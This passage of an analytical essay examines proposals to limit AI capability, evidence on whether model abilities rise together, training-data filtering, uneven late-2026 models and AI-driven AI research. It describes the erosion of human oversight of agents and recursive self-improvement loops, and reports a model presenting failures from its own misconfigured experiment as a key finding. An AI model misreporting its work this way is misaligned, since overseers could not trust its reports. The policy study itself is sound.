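Mowshowitz was criticizing an OpenAI document that relied on designing AI to keep people in control. He made an exception for measures that "no one involved is going to like", which would surely include Aguirre's strict liability and limits on chips. His objection is therefore much stronger against a voluntary plan like Microsoft's than against an enforced cap. It also implies that Aguirre could not keep the tools without the enforcement.

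### OpenAI's moving limit

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on November 30, 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limit would rise over time, and they called it imperative to continue building smarter AI.

They proposed that the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that developers should have to show their safeguards are good enough before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The post suggests perplexity as a common measure, following Pachocki. A perplexity score does not by itself show how far a model exceeds people, so somebody would have to work out how to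 convert one into the other.

Altman and Brockman want a limit even on AI that behaves well. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their argument that a perfectly aligned AI, one whose aims fully match people's, could still be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. This argument is in some tension with their plan to loosen the limits as alignment improves. If perfect alignment would not be enough, better alignment can justify only some of the steps, and the later ones would have to wait until people understand more or can do more.

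How fast the limit rises depends on what counts as a human ability. Suppose the rule allows AI to be twice as capable as a human researcher. If the comparison is with a researcher working alone, the limit will hardly move in ten years. If it is with a researcher using the best AI available, each new model makes the researcher more capable and so raises the limit for the next one. Better tools alone could raise the limit under this second comparison. Vinge noted in 1993 that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. In the statement Landymore quotes, Altman mentions growing human capabilities but does not say which comparison he means.

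The post leaves out most of what a regulator would need. According to Constantin, it does not specify where the first limit would be, who would check compliance, or what the penalty would be for breaking the rules. Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits in a commentary with the same title. That fairly describes what the proposal would restrict today. A requirement to prove safety before each step could still be strict, but only if someone outside the company had the power to refuse permission.

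### What OpenAI said in 2023

Altman and Brockman once argued that superintelligence would be hard to stop. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* had already said that stopping AGI forever was neither possible nor desirable. In May 2023, they and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. They reasoned that the benefits were enormous, the cost of building superintelligence fell every year, and more and more groups were working on it.

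The two positions are compatible, because the 2026 post asks only for a temporary limit. But the reasons given in 2023 also apply to a temporary limit. While it is in force, someone has to detect any developer that secretly exceeds it, and that gets harder each year as costs fall and the number of capable developers grows. A two-year limit needs less surveillance than a permanent one only because it ends before detection gets as hard.

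The 2023 proposal was also more specific about enforcement. It called for an international authority modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The authority would inspect the most powerful AI projects, require audits and restrict the use of their systems. It could find these projects by tracking computing power and energy use. Companies could build models below a high threshold without licenses or audits, so most tools would be unregulated.

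OpenAI also suggested in 2023 that developers could agree to limit how much capability grows each year. Such a limit would slow enhancement without stopping it. If developers had agreed to keep to the pre-April 2024 pace of about 8 points a year on Epoch AI's index, the 20-point gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 would have taken two and a half years instead of about 14 months.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

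Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes pacing, or deliberately slowing the advance of the most capable models. He calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build AI safely. He wants legislation to require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. The legislation would also pace the frontier as a whole and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

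Capability would keep rising under this plan. If developers halved the current growth rate of time horizons, the best models would still cross a tenfold range, but in about two years instead of one. The extra year could be very useful for safety research.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group, doubts that anyone will know how to align superintelligence with high confidence within a year or two. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States does not have a lead of many years over China, so it could not wait that long without an international agreement.

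Lifland would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate a deal, for example one like the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without falling behind. Lifland and Amodei still disagree mainly over Vinge's argument about competition. Both take it seriously, but Lifland thinks a deal could change the incentives and wants to try for one first.

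### A permanent line or a series of steps

The proposals differ most in how long their limits would last.

| Proposal | What it would forbid | What it would keep | Where the line is | When the line moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Systems with high autonomy, generality and intelligence together | Systems with one or two of these, and general systems at human level | Near human level, with limits on computing power | After humanity as a whole decides it is safe |
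| Suleyman, for Microsoft | Open-ended systems with high autonomy | Superhuman systems for particular fields | No number | When Microsoft chooses |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Passing a threshold without adequate safeguards | AI below the current threshold | No number, but the first threshold depends on monitoring | As safeguards and human abilities improve |
| Amodei | Full recursive self-improvement and unpaced progress | Slower enhancement | A limit on speed | Capability keeps rising |

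Aguirre's limit is indefinite. He accepts that people may one day choose to build more powerful systems, but only once they have the scientific understanding and the institutions to do it safely. Until then, the makers of the 2030 coding assistant could compete only on price, reliability and how well it suits the job. Of the four proposals, his comes closest to keeping general capability fixed while tools improve.

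OpenAI's limit would rise in steps, so capability would stay fixed only between them. Suppose each step were 10 points on Epoch AI's index and developers needed two years to show that their safeguards were ready for the next one. Capability would then grow at a third of its recent pace. After ten years it would have risen by 50 points, more than the increase from InstructGPT to GPT-5.

If research continues while a limit is in force, steps have an advantage over an indefinite cap because they would release new methods a little at a time instead of letting them build up unused for years. But every step reopens the argument about whether the safeguards are good enough, and by then the companies may have finished models waiting and a great deal of money at stake. Aguirre's plan leaves the decision about safeguards to humanity as a whole, and Altman and Brockman have not said who would make it.

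## Can one ability be held back while others improve?

Aguirre and Suleyman would each let some of an AI system's abilities improve while limiting others. A plain cap on general capability requires something similar, because buyers of the 2030 coding assistant would want it to get better at their own work while the rest of the model stayed the same. Whether this is possible depends on how closely a model's abilities are linked. Developers can leave a body of knowledge out of a model with little effect on its other abilities, but nobody has shown how to do the same with a general skill such as reasoning or planning, and the most useful tools rely heavily on those skills.

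### How closely abilities rise together

A single number is a good guide to a model's scores on different benchmarks, which it would not be if every model had its own unrelated mix of strengths. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method behind Epoch AI's capabilities index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This covered only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, because most models had never been tested on most of the benchmarks. They used these scores to estimate every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty together.

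This works because the tests overlap. Suppose models A and B have no test in common, but model C shares one test with A and another with B. If A beats C on their shared test and C beats B on theirs, the best fit places A above B.

On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted numbers explained an average of 81% of the variation between models. Ho and colleagues say that no single number can fully describe a model, and the prediction errors followed a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On a benchmark that uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

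Epoch AI found a similar pattern using a different method. It compared how different benchmarks rank the same models, where a correlation of 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. The median correlation was 0.73 across pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs from the same field, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different fields. A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test.

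In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI looked for the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation among models. The best sum captured about half of the variation. It gave every benchmark a positive weight, with similar weights for science questions, coding and competition mathematics. Only one other pattern stood out from the noise, and only barely. Models at one end were good at working as agents and poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five most extreme were all versions of Claude.

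Psychologists have long known that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found the same strong tendency across 39 language models and 14 benchmarks. But researchers disagree about how many factors explain such results. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one 2023 study found a single general factor and another found three, for reasoning, comprehension and language modeling. The blog attributes such conflicts partly to test sets that cover too few kinds of ability.

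Scores on different benchmarks correlate partly because newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything. Almost any two tests will rank GPT-2 from 2019 below Claude Opus 4.5 from 2025. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a long span of release dates will correlate more strongly for this reason. The correlations show that abilities have risen together, but they don't prove that abilities have to rise together.

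### One underlying ability, or many bought together?

Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" and a "contingent" explanation for the common factor in AI scores. In the deep case, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate and developers must work on each, but scores rise together because customers want all of the abilities and developers can afford to improve them all.

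Benchmark scores look much the same in the deep and contingent cases, but the consequences for a bound on capability are very different. If the deep case is right, a developer cannot make an assistant's model much better at billing code without also making it better at chemistry, so nearly all improvement in the tool has to come from outside the model. If the contingent case is right, developers could hold an ability back by not funding it.

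The Claude models are some evidence for the contingent case, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Developers' heavy spending on specialized training data is also evidence for it, since they would have less reason to buy this data if improving one skill improved all the others. But what a model learns from specialized data might still improve many of its other skills.

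The size of these differences matters more for a bound than their existence. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down Epoch AI's index by field. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, with a record 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall, at 164, but higher in software engineering, at 167. Capability has recently grown by about 15 points a year. If the scores by field are on a comparable scale, the six-point gap between Astra's mathematics and software engineering scores equals about five months of progress, and Fable's three-point lead in software engineering equals two or three months.

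Gaps this small are also hard to measure. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put Fable 5.1 at 166 instead of 164, probably because Epoch AI refits the index as new results come in. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and warns that such scores contain substantial noise, so a difference in rank may not reflect a difference in capability.

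Developers' different priorities have led to gaps of months between the leading models' abilities. Neglecting a skill does not seem enough to keep it at a fixed level for years. A deliberate effort might work better, but no leading developer has tried to keep a major skill such as coding or mathematics low while improving the rest.

### Systems built for one job

The surest way to keep an ability out of a system is to build the system only for a different task. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. The company's AlphaFold is more useful. Biologists use it to predict a protein's folded shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Determining that shape used to take long laboratory work. Google DeepMind could make AlphaFold far more accurate without giving it any ability to write software or plan a cyberattack.

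These systems are the best evidence that a tool can improve without general capability, and they are close to what Suleyman has in mind for medicine. But they depend on unusual conditions. A computer can check who won a game of Go, and AlphaFold could learn from the many thousands of protein shapes that biologists had already measured. Few jobs have a clear score and many examples to learn from.

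Language tasks such as translating text or judging whether a review was favorable used to have their own specialized systems, but general models trained to predict web text overtook many of those systems. The coding assistant illustrates why, since it needs general language and reasoning skills even though its job is confined to one hospital. When a manager asks for the software to follow a new insurance rule, the assistant has to read the rule, work out what the manager wants, find the affected code and notice what else the change might break. A narrow system could handle a more limited task, such as learning from past bills which new ones an insurer is likely to reject.

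### Leaving knowledge out of training

Developers who need a general model can still choose what it learns. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to train models that knew as little medicine as possible but were otherwise normal. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge because the models they could train were too small to show much dangerous ability. Medicine was also a fairly demanding choice, since they wanted the models to still learn biology, which overlaps with it.

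They first trained a small classifier to recognize medical tokens. It reads the words on both sides of each token, since a word like "virus" can refer to medicine or to computer security. Then they trained language models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. In the most effective version, they replaced each medical token with a placeholder and did not train the model to predict it. A page about hydroponic farming could lose a phrase about food poisoning and keep everything else.

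The largest model did about as well as random guessing on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the American licensing exam. In its answers to open questions about health, it used medical words but almost always used them wrongly. In one answer, it called bone cysts "a type of bacteria". It predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents instead of tokens had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing power.

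Rathi and Radford found that filtering slightly reduced ability in biology but not in other sciences or in subjects outside science. Filtering was also more effective in larger models. When trained to decline medical questions, the filtered model declined them twice as often as an unfiltered model with the same training, and it did not become noticeably more likely to decline other requests. A developer who leaves a subject out of the training data can therefore still control how the model responds to questions about it.

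In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues worked with larger models and knowledge closer to the real concern. They used a list of suspect terms to help find documents about dangerous biology, removed those documents from the training text, and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. They observed no loss in unrelated abilities.

Together, these experiments are good evidence that bodies of knowledge can be separated, at least in small models. Rathi and Radford do not know whether the results will hold for much larger models, which might learn a subject from the few passages that a filter misses. GPT-2, an earlier model, similarly learned some basic French from scattered phrases in the English web pages OpenAI trained it on.

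Developers find it extremely hard to remove an ability from a base model, so they have to decide what to leave out before pretraining begins. If a government concluded in 2028 that some ability was too dangerous, it could not count on companies to remove that ability from their existing models.

Rathi and Radford suggest that when knowledge is both dangerous and valuable, a company could offer the public a filtered model and keep a complete one for trusted users. This could prevent much misuse, but it would not limit what AI can do, because the complete model would still exist.

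### Why a skill is harder to remove than a body of facts

Filtering works for medicine because medical facts appear mostly in text about medicine. A classifier can recognize that text, and a model trained without it has few other ways to learn what a particular drug does.

Planning is spread across many kinds of text. Recipes, military histories, bug reports and chess commentary all describe people choosing steps to reach a goal, and a model gets some practice at planning by learning to predict what comes next in any of them. Reasoning is just as widespread, appearing in proofs, court judgments and arguments about football. A filter that caught every example would remove most of the text worth training on. Even when filtering out a single subject, with filters that removed between 3% and 50% of tokens, Rathi and Radford found that the stricter filters made models worse at everything.

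They wanted to remove any text that makes a model better at medicine, but their classifier could only recognize text about medicine. The two are close enough that the method worked, although they note that some influential text might pass unnoticed because it never mentions the subject. Filtering by subject would not work for a skill such as reasoning, which has no subject matter for a classifier to recognize.

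Post-training adds to the difficulty because it rewards careful reasoning in almost every field. To stop rewarding careful reasoning, a company would have to give up much of the training that makes the coding assistant useful.

Some abilities, such as hacking, need both specific facts and general skills. The slight loss in biology suggests that filtering does the most harm to abilities closely related to what it removes, and the ability most closely related to hacking is ordinary programming. Finding a flaw to exploit it takes much the same understanding of the code as finding it to fix it. Developers could filter out manuals on breaking into networks, but a model that was very good with software might work out much of their content.

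If developers could hold back general skill, people would perhaps not miss much in ordinary use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, writes that for most purposes Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 will not be appreciably better than its Claude Opus 5.5. He recommends Fable 5.2 for tasks that are difficult, complex or long. A limit would therefore mostly affect work that people can't yet hand over to AI.

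### The uneven models of late 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, recently showed how much their hacking ability has improved. It spent five months working with the security firm SpecterOps to build Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Unlike earlier networks of this kind, which had a weak path for models to find, Zero Energy had stronger defenses and no planted way in.

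Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the test network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the network to hold for much longer.

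The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was actively defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) also stresses that the institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not show what the public can do with them. Those safeguards restrict the use of an ability that the models still have.

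The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its test networks before. These are general investigation and engineering skills. If the models succeeded mainly because of these skills, leaving hacking manuals out of the training data would probably not have stopped GPT-6.2 Astra from succeeding.

Progress on abstract puzzles has been just as fast. ARC-AGI-3 puts a player into small game-like worlds whose rules the player must discover without instructions. Leading models scored under 1% when it came out in March 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on it, and 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 using a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, verified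 the run. With the standard setup the same model scored 70.3%, and Fable 5.2 scored 79%. Changing only the software around GPT-6.2 Astra therefore raised its score by about 30 points.

The same models do much worse at ordinary professional work. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's jobs, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand over the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October round with averages of 65%. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised the work on every one of those tasks if an employee had submitted it.

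In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models. Anyone who makes that mistake has misunderstood the experiment, and being good at mathematics doesn't make up for it. In general, the models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that required judgment.

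The November round is especially hard to reconcile with the idea of a single general capability. Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's capabilities index. A cap based on the index would therefore restrict both models about equally, even though an employer would find Fable 5.2 considerably more useful.

Performance varies even within one field. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on a security test that uses real software and hardware. The model succeeded on 63% of the challenges rated easy, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, and solved none in the top category. It did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so people's ratings did not quite match how difficult the challenges were for the model.

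Weaker areas, such as judgment, are improving too. Epoch AI dropped a simple chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and its staff now partly automate that step. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newest models complete substantially more real freelance projects than their predecessors, at a quality a paying client would accept.

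### Where is "human level"?

Aguirre's proposal depends on a line at human level. For a model with such uneven abilities, that line could be drawn in several places.

*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) considers whether Fable 5.2 has reached AGI. Mollick's test was whether an AI is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, and he concluded that Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. In one task, he asked it to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable 5.2 researched the course, wrote about 35 major works and built a website, which Mollick thinks would have taken people months. He found no major errors, but the first version was joyless and the second was childish. Fable 5.2 could fix each problem within minutes once he pointed it out, but it did not notice any of them itself. Mollick could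 not always tell whether a problem was a weakness in the AI, a difference in taste or his own failure to explain what he wanted, and a court would have the same trouble.

Suppose a regulator averages a model's scores across several fields, with human performance set at 100 in each, and a model scores 150 in mathematics, 130 in computer security and 65 in research work. The average is 115, so the model is illegal. If the regulator adds graphic design, where the model scores 50, the average falls to just under 99 and the model becomes legal.

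A stricter regulator could forbid any model that beats people at anything important. That would rule out the leading models of 2026, and AlphaFold too unless the law exempted narrow systems. A more lenient regulator could forbid only models that match people at everything. GPT-6.2 Astra would then be legal, because Epoch AI would not accept its research work. But by the time a model's weakest skill reached human level, its strongest would be far above it. If judgment reaches that level a year after coding does, coding time horizons will have grown another tenfold by then at the current pace.

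The looser rule, which would hold AI capability only once models match professionals at everything, is dangerous because harmful abilities may come earlier. Models became superb at hacking before they developed reliable research judgment, so a society following this rule would have accepted that hacking ability.

Because models are better at some tasks than others, a separate limit for each ability would suit them better than a single overall limit. A regulator could set a low limit for help with biological weapons and none for translation. The filtering experiments suggest that developers could meet the biological limit fairly easily, since much of that danger lies in specialized knowledge. Each limit would need its own test, though, and tests stop being useful once models can solve them. Zero Energy took five months to build, and the first models to solve it did so the first time AISI tested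 them on it.

Computer security is the hardest skill to limit separately. A limit low enough to exclude GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking would also exclude its programming, unless OpenAI could weaken only the hacking. Customers buy the 2030 assistant for its programming, which is also the skill that matters most for building better AI.

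## Do useful tools stay tools, or do they drive further enhancement?

A better programming assistant can raise general capability even if its makers only set out to build a better product. Customers want it to finish more work without supervision, and training a model to do that tends to make it better at other things too. AI companies also use the assistant to build the next model.

### The pull toward autonomy

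In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which compares routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to someone else. He called this kind of system a tool because it calculates which action would best achieve some result and reports the calculation, whereas an agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. Karnofsky expected that programmers could leave out that last step and keep most of the benefit with much less danger.

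In the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argued that tool AIs would lose to agents, because agents are worth more to their users and because acting makes a system more intelligent.

The economic half of the argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. Speeding up one part of a process helps less and less, because the other parts come to take up most of the time. Suppose a programming job takes nine hours to write and one hour for an engineer to check. If an assistant writes s times as fast as a person, the whole job takes

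$$T = \frac{9}{s} + 1 \ \text{hours}$$

An assistant ten times as fast as a person cuts the job to 1.9 hours, and dropping the engineer's check would roughly halve that. An assistant 100 times as fast cuts the job to 1.09 hours, and dropping the check would leave about five minutes. As the tool improves, keeping the engineer therefore slows the job by a larger factor, even if the engineer's hour costs the same as before.

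The engineer may also stop adding anything. Gwern gives the example of "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. In the late 1990s, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, more and more games were decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

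The other half of the argument is that an agent has more control over how it learns. It can choose which examples to study, how long to work on a question, and when to look something up or run a program, while a tool is limited to what its designers give it. An agent can also behave like a tool by only answering questions, so it should do at least as well as a tool once it has enough experience to know when acting helps.

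Reasoning models partly support this. They learn by attempting problems, and many can run code or search the web while they work. This training accounts for much of o3's lead over GPT-4o. But most of what these models know still comes from pretraining on fixed text, where they make no choices. Choosing what to study is also very different from acting freely in the world. A model can run experiments in a sealed test environment without permission to change a hospital's billing records. The argument about learning gives developers a reason to train models by letting them act, but customers' reason to stop supervising them comes only from the economic argument.

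### From chat assistants to agents

The industry has moved the way Gwern predicted. In October 2024, AI wrote about 25% of Google's new code. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the share reached 50% by fall 2025 and 75% in 2026, and that human developers review the results. By then, Google was shifting to "agentic workflows", in which the systems work more and more autonomously.

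At the start of 2026, the median OpenAI researcher made modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agent work a day at customer prices. The research staff as a whole were getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day they worked themselves, up from less than one before June.

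Google was slow to follow its competitors into agentic coding, and it lost ground to them as a result. Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) quotes a Google DeepMind employee who said the company had not prioritized agentic coding while it was defending its search business from ChatGPT. In July, none of Google's Gemini models was among the ten most used on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models.

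More reliable tools encourage people to delegate more. At one point in 2025, Anthropic found that users were delegating tasks outright to Claude in more conversations than they were working through tasks with it. According to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*, the company thought the likely explanations were that Claude got more things right on the first try and that users trusted it more. If a maker improves only its assistant's dependability, customers will therefore tend to supervise it less and then ask for longer tasks. The time horizon measures task length, so a maker that trains its model to meet this demand is usually enhancing it.

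People also started using agents before they were very reliable. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that agents still failed roughly one attempt in three.

### Can people stay in charge?

Gwern accepts that laws, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but thinks "the pressure will always be there". Airliners are a good example of resistance to that pressure. Autopilots have done much of the flying for decades, and Gwern points out that human error now causes most accidents, but regulators still require pilots, and passengers would probably object to flying without them.

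Liability can work similarly. If an insurer can sue a hospital over false bills, the hospital may pay an engineer to spend an hour checking each change to its billing software, because the hour costs perhaps a hundred dollars and a bad change could produce thousands of wrong bills. Aguirre's strict liability would give the assistant's maker the same incentive. Buyers' preferences can also help, but only where buyers can see the difference, and a patient who notices whether a doctor is in the room won't notice whether anyone read the code behind the bill.

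Such rules need to cover everyone who competes on speed, and the human check has to be real. Gwern describes drone programs in which operational pressure was slowly turning human controllers into rubber stamps. Self-driving cars suggest that legal resistance can also be temporary. Gwern thought people using Google Maps had always wanted to arrive without driving. Driverless cars let them do that, and Stanford HAI reports that these cars have reached mass-scale deployment with promising early safety records. The case for requiring a person gets weaker once an agent has a good record.

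Even a law that worked perfectly would keep people in charge but would not hold AI capability fixed. A company could train a model to act autonomously, which would also give it general skills, and then sell it in a product that limits its autonomy by requiring an engineer to approve each step.

### How a coding tool helps to build its successor

Suppose a researcher at an AI company thinks that showing a model its training text in a different order would make it learn faster. A few years ago, she would have spent a week writing the code, then trained two small models, one with the change and one without, and compared how well they predicted new text. Now she describes the idea to a coding agent, has working code that afternoon, and tests ten versions of it. The company uses the best version to train its next large model. That model then becomes her coding agent, and she tests her next idea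 faster.

This process is an early form of recursive self-improvement. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the idea to the mathematician Irving John Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". In its modern form, it starts with ordinary products. OpenAI sells Codex to programmers, and Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* quotes the company's account of using early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to improve the training of later ones.

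AI companies have published self-reported figures on how much of this work their models do. Salvaggio reports that Anthropic said in May that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its own software. OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 days of agent work to each day of human work covers more than code.

Neither figure shows how much faster the models are improving. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, explains that such shares can mislead because having AI changes what work a company does. If agents write a thousand lines of test code that nobody would otherwise have written, the AI share goes up, but the next model may be no better.

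### How much faster is research going?

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tried to measure how much AI assistance was speeding up improvement of the models themselves. A small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal test results, computing use and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. Growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance, which would mean that AI alone had made the pace about 1.8 times as fast.

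The factor of two is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic commissioned the report and was about to sell shares to the public, when rapid self-improvement helped make AI companies attractive to investors. That is a reason to want the redacted evidence published, though METR would have gained little by inventing a speed-up. Fist and Khan, analysts at the Institute for Progress think tank, point out that Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent acceleration as of August.

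In November, Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up research, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had judged it plausible that the company's models crossed an early warning threshold as far back as July.

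By contrast, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind's October safety report on its new model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research. Parts of the work were becoming automatic, but people remained involved. Both findings come from Google's own assessment of the risks in this kind of research.

A month later, in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave AI a bigger role, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities. He used the term broadly, to mean AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Both statements can be true if each advance takes more work than the last. AI could then be doing much of the extra work while the overall pace stays the same, and removing the agents would slow the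 lab even though adding them did not visibly speed it up. Google's late start on agentic coding may also explain why it saw less of an effect than Anthropic.

### What could slow the loop

Researchers have to test ideas about training on chips, so computing power limits how much coding agents can speed up their work. Suppose a company has enough computing power for 1,000 small experiments a month, but its researchers only have time to write code for 400. Coding agents can raise that 400 to 1,000. After that, writing code even faster only adds to the queue of experiments waiting to run.

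Economists have a simple way to describe less rigid limits. If L is the amount of research labor, human and AI together, and C is the computing power available for experiments, the pace of progress might follow

$$\text{pace} \propto L^{a}\,C^{\,1-a}$$

where a, between 0 and 1, measures how much labor matters. With a at one half and the same chips, ten times as much labor gives 3.2 times the pace, and a hundred times as much gives ten times. If experiments are a hard limit instead, extra labor adds nothing once the chips are full.

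Nobody knows which description is closer. Better researchers get more out of each experiment by choosing ones that are likely to work or testing ideas on smaller models. Speeding up training code also lets the same chips run more experiments, and Fist and Khan report that Anthropic's models now clearly outperform people at a task of this kind. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, so computing power was not yet holding that number down, although the experiments may have become smaller. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) stresses that METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration, though METR was looking only about a year ahead.

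Human judgment is another limit for now. At OpenAI, high-level planning was a tiny fraction of what agents produced, and over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. But this limit is weakening. In an experiment that Fist and Khan describe, Anthropic gave its models an open problem in AI safety and had them propose and test hypotheses. Over five to seven days the models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers given similar time improved it by 23%. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*, Altman and Pachocki wrote in June that AI doing AI research would determine the pace of progress within a few years.

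A cap on capability would not stop the loop by itself, because companies could run more research agents as prices fell, even if the agents never got smarter. Suppose the best models stay at the level of late 2026 while the price of running them falls to a tenth. A company could then have ten times as many agents looking for better training methods for the $600 a day that OpenAI's median researcher was using. If the cap forbade only building stronger models, any methods the agents found would add to the overhang.

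### Allowing coding tools but not AI-led AI research

A government could try to break the loop by letting companies sell coding tools but forbidding them to use those tools to build stronger models. Anthropic has adopted a very mild version of this rule. After training a model that advances the frontier, its researchers will wait 14 days before using it in work meant to make later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, and attributes the shorter wait to commercial pressure. Amodei has said that the company may lengthen it.

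Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a wait of 14 days per generation of Claude hopelessly short. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations separate the start of full self-improvement from some decisive level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, a serious delay if each generation itself takes only a few months.

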